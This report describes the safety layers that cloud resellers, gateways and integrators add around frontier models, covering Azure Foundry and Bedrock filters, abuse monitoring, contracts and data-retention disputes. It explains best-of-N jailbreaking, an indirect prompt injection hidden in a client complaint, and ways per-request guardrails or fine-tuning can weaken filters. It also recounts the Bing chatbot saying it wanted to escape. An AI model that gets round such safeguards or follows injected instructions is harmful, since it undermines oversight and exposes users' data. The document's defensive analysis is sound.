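# Safety layers added by resellers and integrators of frontier AI models

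## Who stands between a model's developer and its user

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A few companies train them, but many organisations that use them never deal with those companies directly, and instead buy access through a cloud platform or use a product that another firm has built around the model. Many of these intermediary firms add safety measures, including filters that stop certain prompts and answers, monitoring for misuse, and rules about what customers may do. These measures add to the safeguards that the model's developer applies, and the two sets can conflict.

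The model developer trains the model and sets its first safeguards. Any company between the developer and the end user is an intermediary. A reseller, usually a cloud platform such as Microsoft Azure or Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to another company's model. A gateway is a service that passes requests to one or more models and can log, route, change or block them. An integrator builds another company's model into its own product or a client's system. The EU's AI Act has its own names for some of these roles, such as "provider" for the model developer. One company can fill several roles. For example, a bank that writes a chat application for its staff is an integrator, and it may also run its own gateway. *AI Supply Chains* (2025), a study of how organisations combine to build AI products, includes an example in which at least four participants contribute to a single product.

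### The path of a request

When a bank employee asks the bank's chat assistant to summarise a client's complaint, the employee types into an application that the bank controls. Such applications are common at large banks. JPMorganChase's portal had 200,000 users by mid-May 2025, according to American Banker's *How JPMorganChase democratized employee access to gen AI*. Goldman Sachs' assistant lets staff choose among models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as well as open-source models, according to Fox Business' *Goldman Sachs announces firmwide launch of AI assistant*.

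The application has access to more information than any other link in the chain. It can hold the employee's identity, the question and the earlier conversation, and it can block a user, or a whole office, before any text leaves the bank. Integrators also change the request here, usually by putting a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) ahead of the user's words. They may attach documents from their own files, in this case the complaint, so the employee's sentence may be a small part of the final request. The bank decides what to store and which model to call, and it can install filters in the application. *Vice President*, a Goldman Sachs job advertisement for its AI safety platform, lists experience with runtime filters and audit logging among the qualifications.

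The request goes next to a gateway. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a typical one: the customer chooses whether to check prompts, answers or both, and whether to ignore, flag or block what the check finds. Kong's *Egress AI Gateways* describes a more extensive setup at its customer Lombard Odier, a Swiss private bank. Network rules let the bank's applications reach outside AI services only through the gateway, which handles authentication so that each application doesn't need its own access keys. A plug-in that the bank built looks for personal data in each outgoing prompt, classifies it, and either blocks the prompt or replaces the sensitive fields with placeholders, depending on the class. The gateway also adds a note telling the model that the placeholders are there. In the case of the complaint, every company further along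 would see a placeholder instead of the client's name. Kong gives no figures for how often the plug-in misses a name or blocks a harmless prompt.

The request leaves the bank's control when it reaches the cloud platform. Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models on Azure itself and states that prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI. Its content filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or labels some text, checks every prompt in real time. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories) look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grade each at one of four levels from safe to high. If a prompt's level is high enough to be blocked, the bank's application receives an error code instead of an answer. Microsoft may also set aside a sample of a customer's prompts and answers when its systems detect signs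 of abuse. AI models review the sample first. If human review is needed, Microsoft stores the material in the customer's chosen geography, where authorised employees read it.

The arrangement is different when Microsoft sells Claude through the same platform. Microsoft says Anthropic operates the model and processes the data, while Azure supplies the login, access controls and billing. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported that automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's trust and safety staff. It also quoted an anonymous practitioner on Reddit whose client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Anthropic's models by this route because of concerns about where the data goes. This is only one comment, but it illustrates why a bank needs to know which company runs the model as well as which one bills for it.

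The model then receives the assembled text and produces an answer or a refusal. It keeps no copy of the exchange, though the systems around it may store one.

The answer travels back through the same companies, and each can act on it again. On Azure, the classifiers check the answer too. If the call returns the whole answer at once, a blocked answer normally comes back empty, with a label that names the content filter as the reason. If the application displays text as the model writes it, the platform releases the answer in segments and stops when the filter detects a problem, so the employee may see the start of a reply that breaks off. If the filter is down or too slow, the answer goes through unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. Unless the application checks for that message, it will handle the answer as if it had been filtered.

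Software at the gateway can scan the answer again for sensitive data, and Lombard Odier's plug-in replaces the placeholders with the original details. The application shows the result to the employee and may keep a record. A filter's block carries a machine-readable code, but a model's refusal arrives as ordinary text, so a bank that counts only the codes will underestimate how often its staff are turned down.

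No company in this chain sees all of it. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors tend to test either the model alone or the finished application as a black box, and so miss what happens between the parts. In their hypothetical example, an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed" to a workplace support chatbot. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside AI service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis, a second model writes a crisis response, and the company ends up with a formal report on a moment of ordinary stress, although each component may have done what its owner wanted.

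### Four kinds of safeguard

Developers build the first safeguard into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests, so the safeguard remains when an intermediary supplies the model. An intermediary cannot remove this training through ordinary use, although a system prompt can make the model slightly more or less cautious. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own examples, changes the model itself and can weaken its refusals. Microsoft tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses and records whether each one can be deployed.

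Content filters are the easiest safeguard for an intermediary to add, because they need no access to the model's internals. FINOS's *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, recommends placing them between the model and its users, between parts of an application, and between the model and its data sources. A filter can stop something harmless (a wrongful block) or let something harmful through (a miss). An intermediary can loosen its own filters and any that the platform lets it configure, but it can't control those the developer runs. Customers who loosen a platform's filters sometimes lose other benefits. Microsoft's detector for copied source code is optional, for example, but a customer may need it switched on to qualify for the company's Customer Copyright Commitment, under which Microsoft defends customers against copyright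 claims.

Abuse monitoring means looking for misuse across many requests, often after the fact. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until some version gets past the safeguards. A filter that judges each request separately is unlikely to recognise these attempts as a single attack. Monitoring needs stored data, so it conflicts with zero data retention, an arrangement under which nobody keeps prompts and answers after serving the request.

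An intermediary can monitor its own traffic, but it can also weaken monitoring by the companies upstream, sometimes unintentionally. Some Azure customers get permission to opt out of human review, and Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate. A gateway that hides names, or sends thousands of employees' traffic under one credential, also gives the companies upstream less information for monitoring.

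The remaining safeguard is the contract. A usage policy sets out what a customer may not do with a model, and the seller enforces it by suspending accounts. Each seller in the chain adds its own terms to the earlier ones. AWS sells access to models through its Bedrock service. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS looks for breaches of both its own terms and the model developers' terms, and may suspend a customer who breaks them or does not answer questions. AWS's *Designing trust and safety into Amazon Bedrock powered applications* asks any customer who receives an abuse report to acknowledge it within 24 hours, investigate, fix the cause and report back. The report includes only a small sample of prompt identifiers, and Bedrock's logging is off by default, so a customer who never turned it on may have little to investigate with.

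An intermediary can add stricter terms for its own users, but it cannot waive the developer's terms. In April 2026, Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* reported that Goldman had consulted Anthropic, read its contract strictly, and concluded that its Hong Kong employees should not use any Anthropic products. The bank removed Claude from its internal platform there because of the contract, not because a filter had flagged anything.

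### Why intermediaries add layers

One motive is legal and commercial exposure. When a chatbot gives bad advice, the customer's complaint goes to the company whose name is on the chatbot. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, builds an economic model around this situation, with travel agencies as the example: an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. The model has four stages. The developer decides how much safety training data to pay for (n). Each firm bargains with the developer over its access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety data to add for itself (k), and finally the firms compete for customers. A firm's cost per unit of output, before fees, is

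c = a + b / (k + (n + 1)^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the weight of accidents caused by imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data reduces them. The exponent ρ discounts the developer's data, because a firm's own data fits its task better.

Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may spend too little, because its fees do not capture the full benefit of its spending. In the basic model only the firms pay for accidents, though Tsoy reports that a version with a liable developer behaves similarly. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, and because it treats safety spending as extra training data, its conclusion applies to added filters only by analogy. Still, it gives a reason to expect intermediaries to keep adding protection even when developers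 improve theirs.

Customers in regulated sectors bring further requirements, some about who may see data and others about control and records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and want their own cleared staff to review any flagged text. A FINOS mapping sets out regulatory expectations on oversight, outsourcing and record-keeping, and includes controls such as AI firewalls and leak detection. FINOS's reference design for systems of AI agents is stricter, requiring every call to a model to pass through a gateway that inspects inputs and outputs against policy.

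A company that uses several models also has a practical reason to run its own safety layer. Goldman's staff can switch between models from rival developers, each with its own refusals and filters. Applying the same rules to every model at the gateway gives the bank one standard to test, document and explain to a supervisor.

A company can also distrust a developer's defaults without thinking them bad. FINOS's *AI Governance Framework* (2026) warns that a developer may change a model, or the hidden instructions that guide it, without telling customers. A change meant to improve safety can still alter answers that a bank has already tested and approved. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the research firm Forrester, says that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of the guardrails on its newer models, so an enterprise still needs its own for anything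 it wants to detect or prevent. A developer's safeguards may, for example, work very well against bioweapons but do nothing to stop a banker from pasting client records into a prompt.

### Why developers want safeguards that travel with the model

Developers worry that if one seller of a model has weak safeguards, people blocked by the others can go there, so the most lenient seller sets the level of protection for everyone. Anthropic's *Covered Models* addresses this with policies for its most capable models that apply on every platform that sells them, including third-party clouds. The main policy requires platforms to keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, and that some of it involves credentials stolen from legitimate enterprise customers. Traffic sent with stolen credentials can look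 legitimate until someone compares it with the customer's earlier traffic.

The requirement also has drawbacks for the developer. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported that Anthropic expected it to be unpopular and to carry real business risk, especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have since proposed ways to monitor stored traffic without reading it themselves. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it planned to roll out from autumn 2026, customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems analyse the data and send any flags to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which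 it can use to decide whether to restrict the account.

Both designs suit a bank that wants to catch an intruder or a rogue employee. They are weaker when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the people best placed to read the evidence work for that customer. OpenAI's signal still leaves it some power to act in that case, but with very little information.

### Whose policy wins, who sees misuse, and who must act

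When one layer would allow a request and another would block it, the stricter one usually prevails, because any layer can stop a request but none can make the next one accept it. An intermediary that adds filters can therefore make a model more restrictive far more easily than it can make it more permissive. This rule fails when two policies are incompatible, such as when a developer insists on storing prompts and a customer forbids it. Either one side gives way or the customer goes without the model, and the outcome depends on contracts and bargaining power as much as on software.

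Each party also has only a partial view of misuse. The bank knows which employee typed the prompt, but not whether the same wording has turned up at fifty other companies. The cloud platform may be able to compare its customers, within the limits of what it stores, but it knows little about any employee's job. The developer knows its model's weaknesses best, but on some platforms it receives none of the traffic. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) concludes that if regulators placed the whole burden on one party, that party would be liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

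Who must act or report is fairly clear for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI says that the law requires it to report apparent material of this kind, and it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention. AWS may review flagged images on Bedrock and file a report with the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and it reminds customers that they may have their own legal duties. For a fraud attempt, a cyberattack or dangerous advice, the duty varies with the country, the contract and the company's place in the chain, and the company that first notices the problem may not be the one that must report it.

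## Microsoft Foundry's different safeguards for OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic models

Microsoft Foundry, formerly Azure AI Foundry, is the part of Azure where customers choose AI models and connect them to their own applications. Its catalogue includes models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok. Customers can buy all of them through one Azure account, but their safeguards differ. Microsoft filters OpenAI's models by default and monitors their use for signs of abuse. It added a default filter to Grok 4 after testing in 2025. It does not filter Claude, which Anthropic runs itself.

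A model's safeguards on Foundry depend largely on who sells it. Microsoft sells some models itself and calls them "sold by Azure". Other companies, including Anthropic, sell their models through Foundry under their own terms. Microsoft classes Claude as a "Non-Microsoft Product".

### The default filter on OpenAI models

The bank's request in the earlier example passed through this filter, which covers hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Under the default settings, which Microsoft's *Configure content filters* describes, it blocks text that it grades medium or high in any of these categories and lets through text that it grades low or safe. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* defines the levels roughly as follows:

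- Safe: the subject comes up in a general, journalistic, scientific or medical context.
- Low: the text expresses prejudiced or opinionated views, uses stereotypes, or depicts harm at low intensity, for example in a game or a novel.
- Medium: the text insults or intimidates an identity group, shows someone seeking or carrying out harmful instructions, or glorifies harm at medium intensity.
- High: the text gives explicit and severe harmful instructions, or endorses extreme or illegal harm.

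By default, the filters should allow a mild fight scene in a novel but block a string of insults against an ethnic group. Phrases like "medium intensity" are imprecise, so much depends on how the classifier scores the content. Microsoft's default for image generators is stricter and also blocks content at the low level.

By default, Foundry also checks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules, and for known text (such as song lyrics) and public source code in the answers. It does not check by default for indirect attacks, in which someone hides instructions to the model inside a document. For example, a client's complaint could contain hidden text telling the bank's assistant to reveal other clients' details. The check that might catch this would work only if the bank had switched it on and the bank's application marked which part of the prompt was the document.

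Any customer can change the filter's severity threshold, with separate settings for prompts and answers. The strictest setting blocks content rated low severity or higher, and the loosest blocks only content rated high. Customers need Microsoft's approval to switch the filter off or to have it label text without blocking any. Only "managed customers" may apply, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one. Any customer can turn off the jailbreak check without approval.

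Microsoft's June 2026 overview of guardrails labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high threshold "most restrictive". These labels are reversed, because a filter set to low blocks the most content, catching low, medium and high severity. An administrator who trusted the labels could loosen the filter while trying to tighten it.

A company's own developers can also undo a strict setting. Although the strictest filter usually prevails between companies, Foundry itself applies the more specific setting, even if it is weaker. Customers save their choices as a named set of controls, which Microsoft calls a guardrail, and attach it to a model. A developer can name a different saved guardrail in a single request, and it overrides the model's guardrail for that request. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as search or email, can have their own guardrails,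 which replace the model's completely. In one of Microsoft's examples, a model and an agent built on it have different thresholds for violence, and the agent has no violence check on its use of tools. Foundry applies only the agent's settings, so it does not check for violence in what the agent sends to its tools or in what they return.

Scanning slows responses, which gives customers another reason to use fewer checks. Microsoft estimates that each scanning point adds about 50 to 100 milliseconds. It advises customers to start with restrictive settings and relax them after testing, but also advises those with heavy traffic to start with only the essential controls.

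The harm checks on prompts look at the user's latest message, so they may miss a harmful request spread over several messages. Abuse monitoring then has to catch this misuse.

### From a flag to a suspended account

Abuse monitoring for OpenAI models starts with classifiers that grade content the same way the filter does. Microsoft's algorithms then compute a score from how often the classifiers find harmful content in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether the behaviour seems deliberate. Repeated jailbreak attempts or a large volume of severe content would raise the score far more than an occasional insult. Microsoft does not disclose the score at which it acts.

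An AI model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and the monitoring system does not store what that model processes. A Microsoft employee reviews the material if the automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low. Employees can open the material only on secure workstations and with a team manager's approval. For Azure resources in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

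If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain what happened or fix it. Microsoft may suspend or end access if the customer does neither, or if the abuse is severe or recurring. The customer may not have written any of the prompts. If it is a company that sells a chatbot to the public, abuse by a few users could lead to all of them losing the service, so the company has a strong reason to monitor its users itself.

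Customers need separate permissions to switch off the filter and to opt out of human review, an option Microsoft calls modified abuse monitoring. Microsoft still notifies customers of possible abuse after they opt out and expects them to respond, so a law firm might have to investigate an alert about prompts that nobody at Microsoft has read. A customer with both permissions could run a model with no blocking by the harm filter and no human reviewer, so Microsoft would depend on automated detection alone.

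### How Grok got a default filter

When Microsoft added xAI's Grok 3 to the catalogue in May 2025, it presented content filtering as the customer's choice. *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025) said customers could "dial the safety settings up or down", depending on whether they wanted as much openness as possible for research or strict guardrails for a public-facing application.

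Microsoft was more careful with Grok 4 than with the previous version. In July 2025, a few days before Musk introduced Grok 4, the Grok chatbot posted a series of pro-Hitler messages on X. According to reporting by The Verge, summarised in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), the posts caused considerable concern at Microsoft because it was preparing to offer Grok 4 on Azure. Its red team, which attacks systems to find weaknesses, tested the model throughout July, and one source described some of the first reports as "very ugly". Microsoft then prepared a private preview for a small number of customers, although it usually puts new OpenAI models on Azure on the day of their release.

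The posts on X were weak evidence of how Grok 4 would behave on Azure, because they predated Grok 4's launch and came from a finished chatbot with its own instructions and settings. The red team's results were directly relevant to the model Microsoft planned to sell, but the public account of them relies on one unnamed source and gives no figures. Microsoft declined to attribute any statement about its plans to a named spokesperson.

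Later in 2025 Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Foundry customers, as Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials* reported. This time the filter was on by default. Hate is one of its four categories, so it at least addresses the kind of failure that had worried Microsoft. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says that the two companies had spent the previous month improving the model's "responsible design" and that Microsoft had tested it for safety and compliance. Microsoft also warned that Grok 4 is "not a deploy and forget model" and urged customers to add checks for their own field and monitor the model's answers. It didn't say whether the model itself had changed since the first red-team reports.

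The price of Grok 4 on Azure included the filter. Microsoft charged $5.50 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $27.50 per million output tokens, both about 83% more than the $3 and $15 it had announced for Grok 3. Microsoft did not say how much of the price was for the filter, and much of the increase may reflect a more capable model. For some other models, Microsoft could bill for filtering separately. When the filter blocked something on those models, the customer paid for both the check and the call to the model.

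By June 2026, Microsoft applied its default guardrail to every model sold by Azure except audio models, and only approved customers could switch it off. Microsoft offered Grok 3 as one of these models, and any newer Grok model sold on the same basis comes with the guardrail on. Customers can still adjust the threshold, but they have less freedom than the Grok 3 announcement suggested. In the older version of the Foundry portal, customers could disable filtering on some models with a switch on the deployment page.

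### Claude, which Anthropic runs itself

For many models that Microsoft hosts, Microsoft is the data processor, meaning it handles data on the customer's behalf, and it does not share prompts or answers with the model's developer. Anthropic is the data processor for Claude, and customers agree to Anthropic's terms when they buy access. Microsoft gives Anthropic these customers' contact details and usage volumes.

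Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two hosting options, one on Azure's infrastructure and one on Anthropic's. Anthropic operates the service in both. As of November 2026, the Azure option was available for some models in the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku families. Customers who wanted Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models, had to use Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer who takes "hosted on Azure" to mean "run by Microsoft" will therefore be wrong about who can see flagged prompts.

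Under the Azure option, content that Anthropic keeps for safety review stays on Azure's infrastructure, while related data such as classifier scores and identifiers goes to Anthropic's systems. InfoQ had reported in July 2026 that flagged prompts could leave Azure. Anthropic's later description is more specific, but a European bank could still have objections. Customers can choose to keep processing within the United States, but not within Europe. How long Anthropic keeps Claude traffic depends partly on the model.

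As of mid-2026, Microsoft's default filter in Foundry did not cover Claude, though Microsoft's statements on this conflict. In May 2026, Microsoft told Claude customers to set up content safety themselves, because Foundry has no built-in content filtering for Claude when they deploy it. The June 2026 documentation limits the default guardrail to models sold by Azure, and Microsoft does not count Claude as one of them. Microsoft's page on default safety in the older Foundry portal is too broad. It says that the protection applies to "all models" except audio ones, which would seem to include Claude.

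Claude still has the refusals that Anthropic trained into it and any classifiers that Anthropic runs. Claude Fable 5, for example, came with extra classifiers for "dual-use" content, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. These classifiers serve a different purpose from Azure's filter, which covers four categories of harm. Replacing an OpenAI model with Claude therefore changes the safeguards too. A company that wants the same filter on both has to connect Microsoft's Content Safety service to Claude on its own.

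The company would also have to change how its software recognises a block. Azure's filter returns an error when it blocks a prompt, but when the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 stop a request, the application gets a response marked as successful, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. An application that checks only for errors would miss the refusal. Anthropic does not charge for the input in a refused request.

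Microsoft offers some controls of its own around Claude. Besides the access controls, it advertises a Foundry service that evaluates agents' responses and can block those that violate the customer's rules. Anthropic recommends that customers keep logs of their activity for at least 30 days so that they can investigate problems, and Azure provides the tools for this. Each response from Claude carries one request number for Anthropic's systems and another for Azure's. A customer who asks for help should give both, because each company has only part of the record.

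Microsoft's documentation from mid-2026 says that Anthropic also had sole discretion over who could use its Mythos models, with priority for defensive cybersecurity, so an Azure subscription alone was not enough.

### The joint safety board and the Bing test in India

Filters and monitoring apply once a model is in use, but Microsoft and OpenAI also agreed to review some models before release. For the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes the companies had established in 2021. A model that reached a set capability threshold would go through a review before its first release or before a company built it into another product. The review included work to discover what the model could do. Microsoft said that several frontier models, including GPT-4, had gone through the process.

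Microsoft had reportedly given the public access to GPT-4 without the board's clearance. The model powered the new version of its search engine, Bing, whose chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney. Soon after the launch in February 2023, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it was in love with him and wanted to escape the search engine. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the chatbot months earlier. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* dated the public test to November 2022 and said that similar problems were already evident.

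The claim about the board comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which found that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, and that the users in India did not know they were using GPT-4. The complaints from the time are good evidence that the test took place, but not of whether the board had approved it.

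Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the board's process does not contradict this account, because the review could have come after the test in India. The order matters because the board was meant to find problems before the public did. Unlike a filter, which blocks requests automatically, a review board can prevent a release only if the company releasing the model waits for its decision. Here that company was Microsoft, which also helped run the board. It is unclear whether the board still exists.

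### Microsoft's retrained version of DeepSeek R1

Microsoft has also changed another company's model directly. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released its weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can train it further. Microsoft offered the original on Azure in January 2025 (Microsoft, *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, 2025), then made its own version, MAI-DS-R1.

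The original R1 would not answer many questions on politically sensitive topics. Microsoft retrained it, and *MAI-DS-R1*, the document that accompanies the retrained model, gives the aims as reducing restrictions that follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions and improving protection against harmful content. Microsoft used about 350,000 examples in several languages on topics where people had reported bias, and added 110,000 examples about safety and refusal from a dataset called Tulu 3. The original R1 generated the reasoning and final answers for both sets.

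To test the first aim, Microsoft gave MAI-DS-R1 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on topics that R1 had blocked. The model responded to 99.3% of them. (The document says that it "blocked" 99.3%, but the context makes clear that this is a mistake.) R1-1776, a version of R1 retrained by the AI search company Perplexity, matched this rate, but Microsoft rated MAI-DS-R1's answers as more relevant. Microsoft also measured relevance because a model could respond to every prompt and still avoid the question.

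Microsoft tested the models for harmful content with 320 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. The requests covered eight subjects, including cybercrime, harassment, and chemical and biological threats. MAI-DS-R1 complied less often than either R1 or R1-1776, and its general reasoning was about as good as R1's. These are Microsoft's own tests, with an average of only 40 harmful requests per subject, so they are weak evidence about rare failures or determined attackers. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1 may still produce harmful content and may be vulnerable to adversarial prompts. It recommends adding content filters and continuous monitoring.

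Retraining can make a model give answers it has learned to avoid, such as some about Chinese history, which Azure's filter cannot do. The changes also remain when someone downloads the model and runs it outside Azure, where Microsoft's default filter and abuse monitoring no longer apply. However, an intermediary needs the weights to retrain a model, and people have to choose the new version over the original. Microsoft's version, MAI-DS-R1, may not have found many users. According to *Microsoft AI*, a listing on the gateway service OpenRouter, no provider there has served it since 12 December 2025.

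## Amazon Bedrock and the data-retention rule for Claude Fable 5

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others alongside Amazon's own. Until June 2026, the developers of these models never saw the prompts that customers sent through Bedrock, and many regulated companies chose it for that reason. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5 and required every platform that sold it to keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. AWS told customers that this data would leave its security boundary, and regulated companies objected. By the end of November, AWS was storing the data itself without sharing it with Anthropic, and some customers could keep it in their own cloud storage instead.

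### The safeguards around Claude on Bedrock

A request to Claude on Bedrock has to satisfy rules from Anthropic, from AWS and sometimes from the customer's own administrators.

The refusals Anthropic trained into the model come with it. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide for public-sector customers, warns that refusals differ between model families and between versions of the same model, so an upgrade can break a working application. Fable 5 adds extra classifiers to the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to a small group of vetted customers.

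At launch, AWS said that when a harmful prompt concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer it instead of Fable 5, and the customer would pay the Opus price. AWS also warns in its Bedrock documentation that Fable 5 refuses materially more often than earlier Claude models, and tells customers to design their software to handle this. If an answer is blocked partway through, the customer still pays for the text already written.

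Anthropic is also the legal seller of Claude on Bedrock, although AWS itself sells some other developers' models there, such as Alibaba's Qwen. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces Anthropic's terms. Customers must follow Anthropic's usage policy, answer the company's reasonable questions about who they are and how they use Claude, and take responsibility for everything that happens under their accounts. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer or any of the customer's users has broken the policy. It promises to make a reasonable effort to give written notice but accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

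AWS enforces its own acceptable use policy as well as Anthropic's, so either company can cut a customer off.

Customers control only the last layer, a content filter called Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. Unlike Azure's filter for OpenAI's models, which is on by default, Guardrails does nothing until a customer sets it up. AWS says customers can block chosen topics, set how strictly to filter harmful content, and have sensitive information redacted. According to Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI*, Guardrails can also check images, and administrators can use access permissions to enforce it across an organisation. A monitor mode lets them test a filter before they apply it.

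### A police analyst's blocked request

AWS's guide for blocked customers gives the example of law enforcement analysts who review threatening messages. Healthcare providers who process crisis intervention notes and companies that moderate content have the same problem.

If an analyst wants Claude to summarise a series of threats against a witness, the model developer's policy may prohibit this lawful work even if AWS's own policy allows it. AWS says that developers' policies can limit uses in criminal justice, surveillance, facial recognition and predictive policing. Some of these limits are absolute, but a developer may waive others for a customer who applies for an exception. AWS advises customers to check the developer's policy before they spend any engineering time on a model.

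Even with the developer's permission, Claude may still refuse because the threats are violent text. Neither the contract nor the police department can change what Anthropic trained Claude to decline. If the department has set Guardrails to block violent content, that filter may also stop the messages before Claude receives them, though the department can loosen it.

AWS says that safety mechanisms "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need". This is slightly too strong, because a model can consider an explanation in the prompt. However, it cannot confirm that the user is a police analyst.

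As a remedy, AWS suggests testing several other models with realistic material and recording how often each one completes the task, which subjects lead to refusals, how accurate the answers are, and whether small changes in wording alter the result. This is sensible advice for a police department, but it would also help someone with bad intentions find the most permissive model in the catalogue, which is a worry for developers when several sellers compete. Bedrock has a partial defence, because AWS's abuse detection covers the customer's account whichever model the customer picks.

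### The June rule

On 9 June 2026, the day it released Fable 5, Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for what it called Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, including those that reached Claude through Bedrock. Anthropic said its employees could open a conversation only if its systems had flagged potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small set of approved reviewers would read these conversations using tools that prevented copying, and a log they could not alter would record each access.

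According to the June version of AWS's *Data retention*, customers had to agree to the rule before using Fable 5 on Bedrock by changing their account's retention setting to "provider_data_share". By doing so, they instructed AWS to keep their data and share it with the developer.

AWS and Anthropic gave different accounts of where the data would go. AWS wrote in its launch notice that the data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary", while Anthropic wrote that data from Bedrock "stays in your AWS environment". In a critique for the security firm Securosis, Chris Farris guessed that both statements could be true if the data stayed on AWS's storage and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. He complained that neither company had given a clear answer in writing.

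Farris's main objection applied wherever the data was stored. He argued that Bedrock's value was in being a neutral party between companies and model developers. If Anthropic could read the traffic, customers were getting much the same service as they would from Anthropic directly, with fewer features.

InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explained that the rule would make Anthropic a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data on behalf of another processor. Regulated customers would have to amend contracts, update their lists of sub-processors and reassess their legal basis for each use. US healthcare companies need a business associate agreement with any company that handles patient data for them. Many had one with AWS, but it was unclear whether they would need another with Anthropic, or whether Anthropic would offer one.

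Some of the criticism went too far. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR allows companies to store personal data for a limited time if they have a legal basis, so InfoQ's description of extra legal work is more accurate. Farris also warned that US authorities could demand the stored prompts under the CLOUD Act, which applies to data held by American companies even if it is abroad. AWS is also an American company, so its customers already faced this risk for anything they stored there. The rule created a new problem because prompts that had previously left no record would now be kept for 30 days, and a second company might have to hand them over.

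InfoQ quoted a German practitioner who called the rule a "deal breaker", but this was one anonymous Reddit comment. The best evidence that the objections were widespread is Anthropic's later acknowledgement that many enterprises, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention.

Farris was also angry about how AWS introduced the setting. Security teams got no warning. Anyone with the right kind of access key could change the setting for a whole account with one command, and the change appeared in a different log from the one most monitoring tools used. AWS's launch notice included commands for turning sharing on, but AWS only later published instructions for blocking it across an organisation, and did not announce them.

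On 12 June, three days after the launch, AWS withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users at Anthropic's request. Anthropic cited a US government export control directive, so the withdrawal was separate from the retention dispute, but it shows how little control a reseller has over another company's model. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock with what AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* calls "even stronger guardrails", and the retention rule still applied.

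### From the September announcement to the November beta

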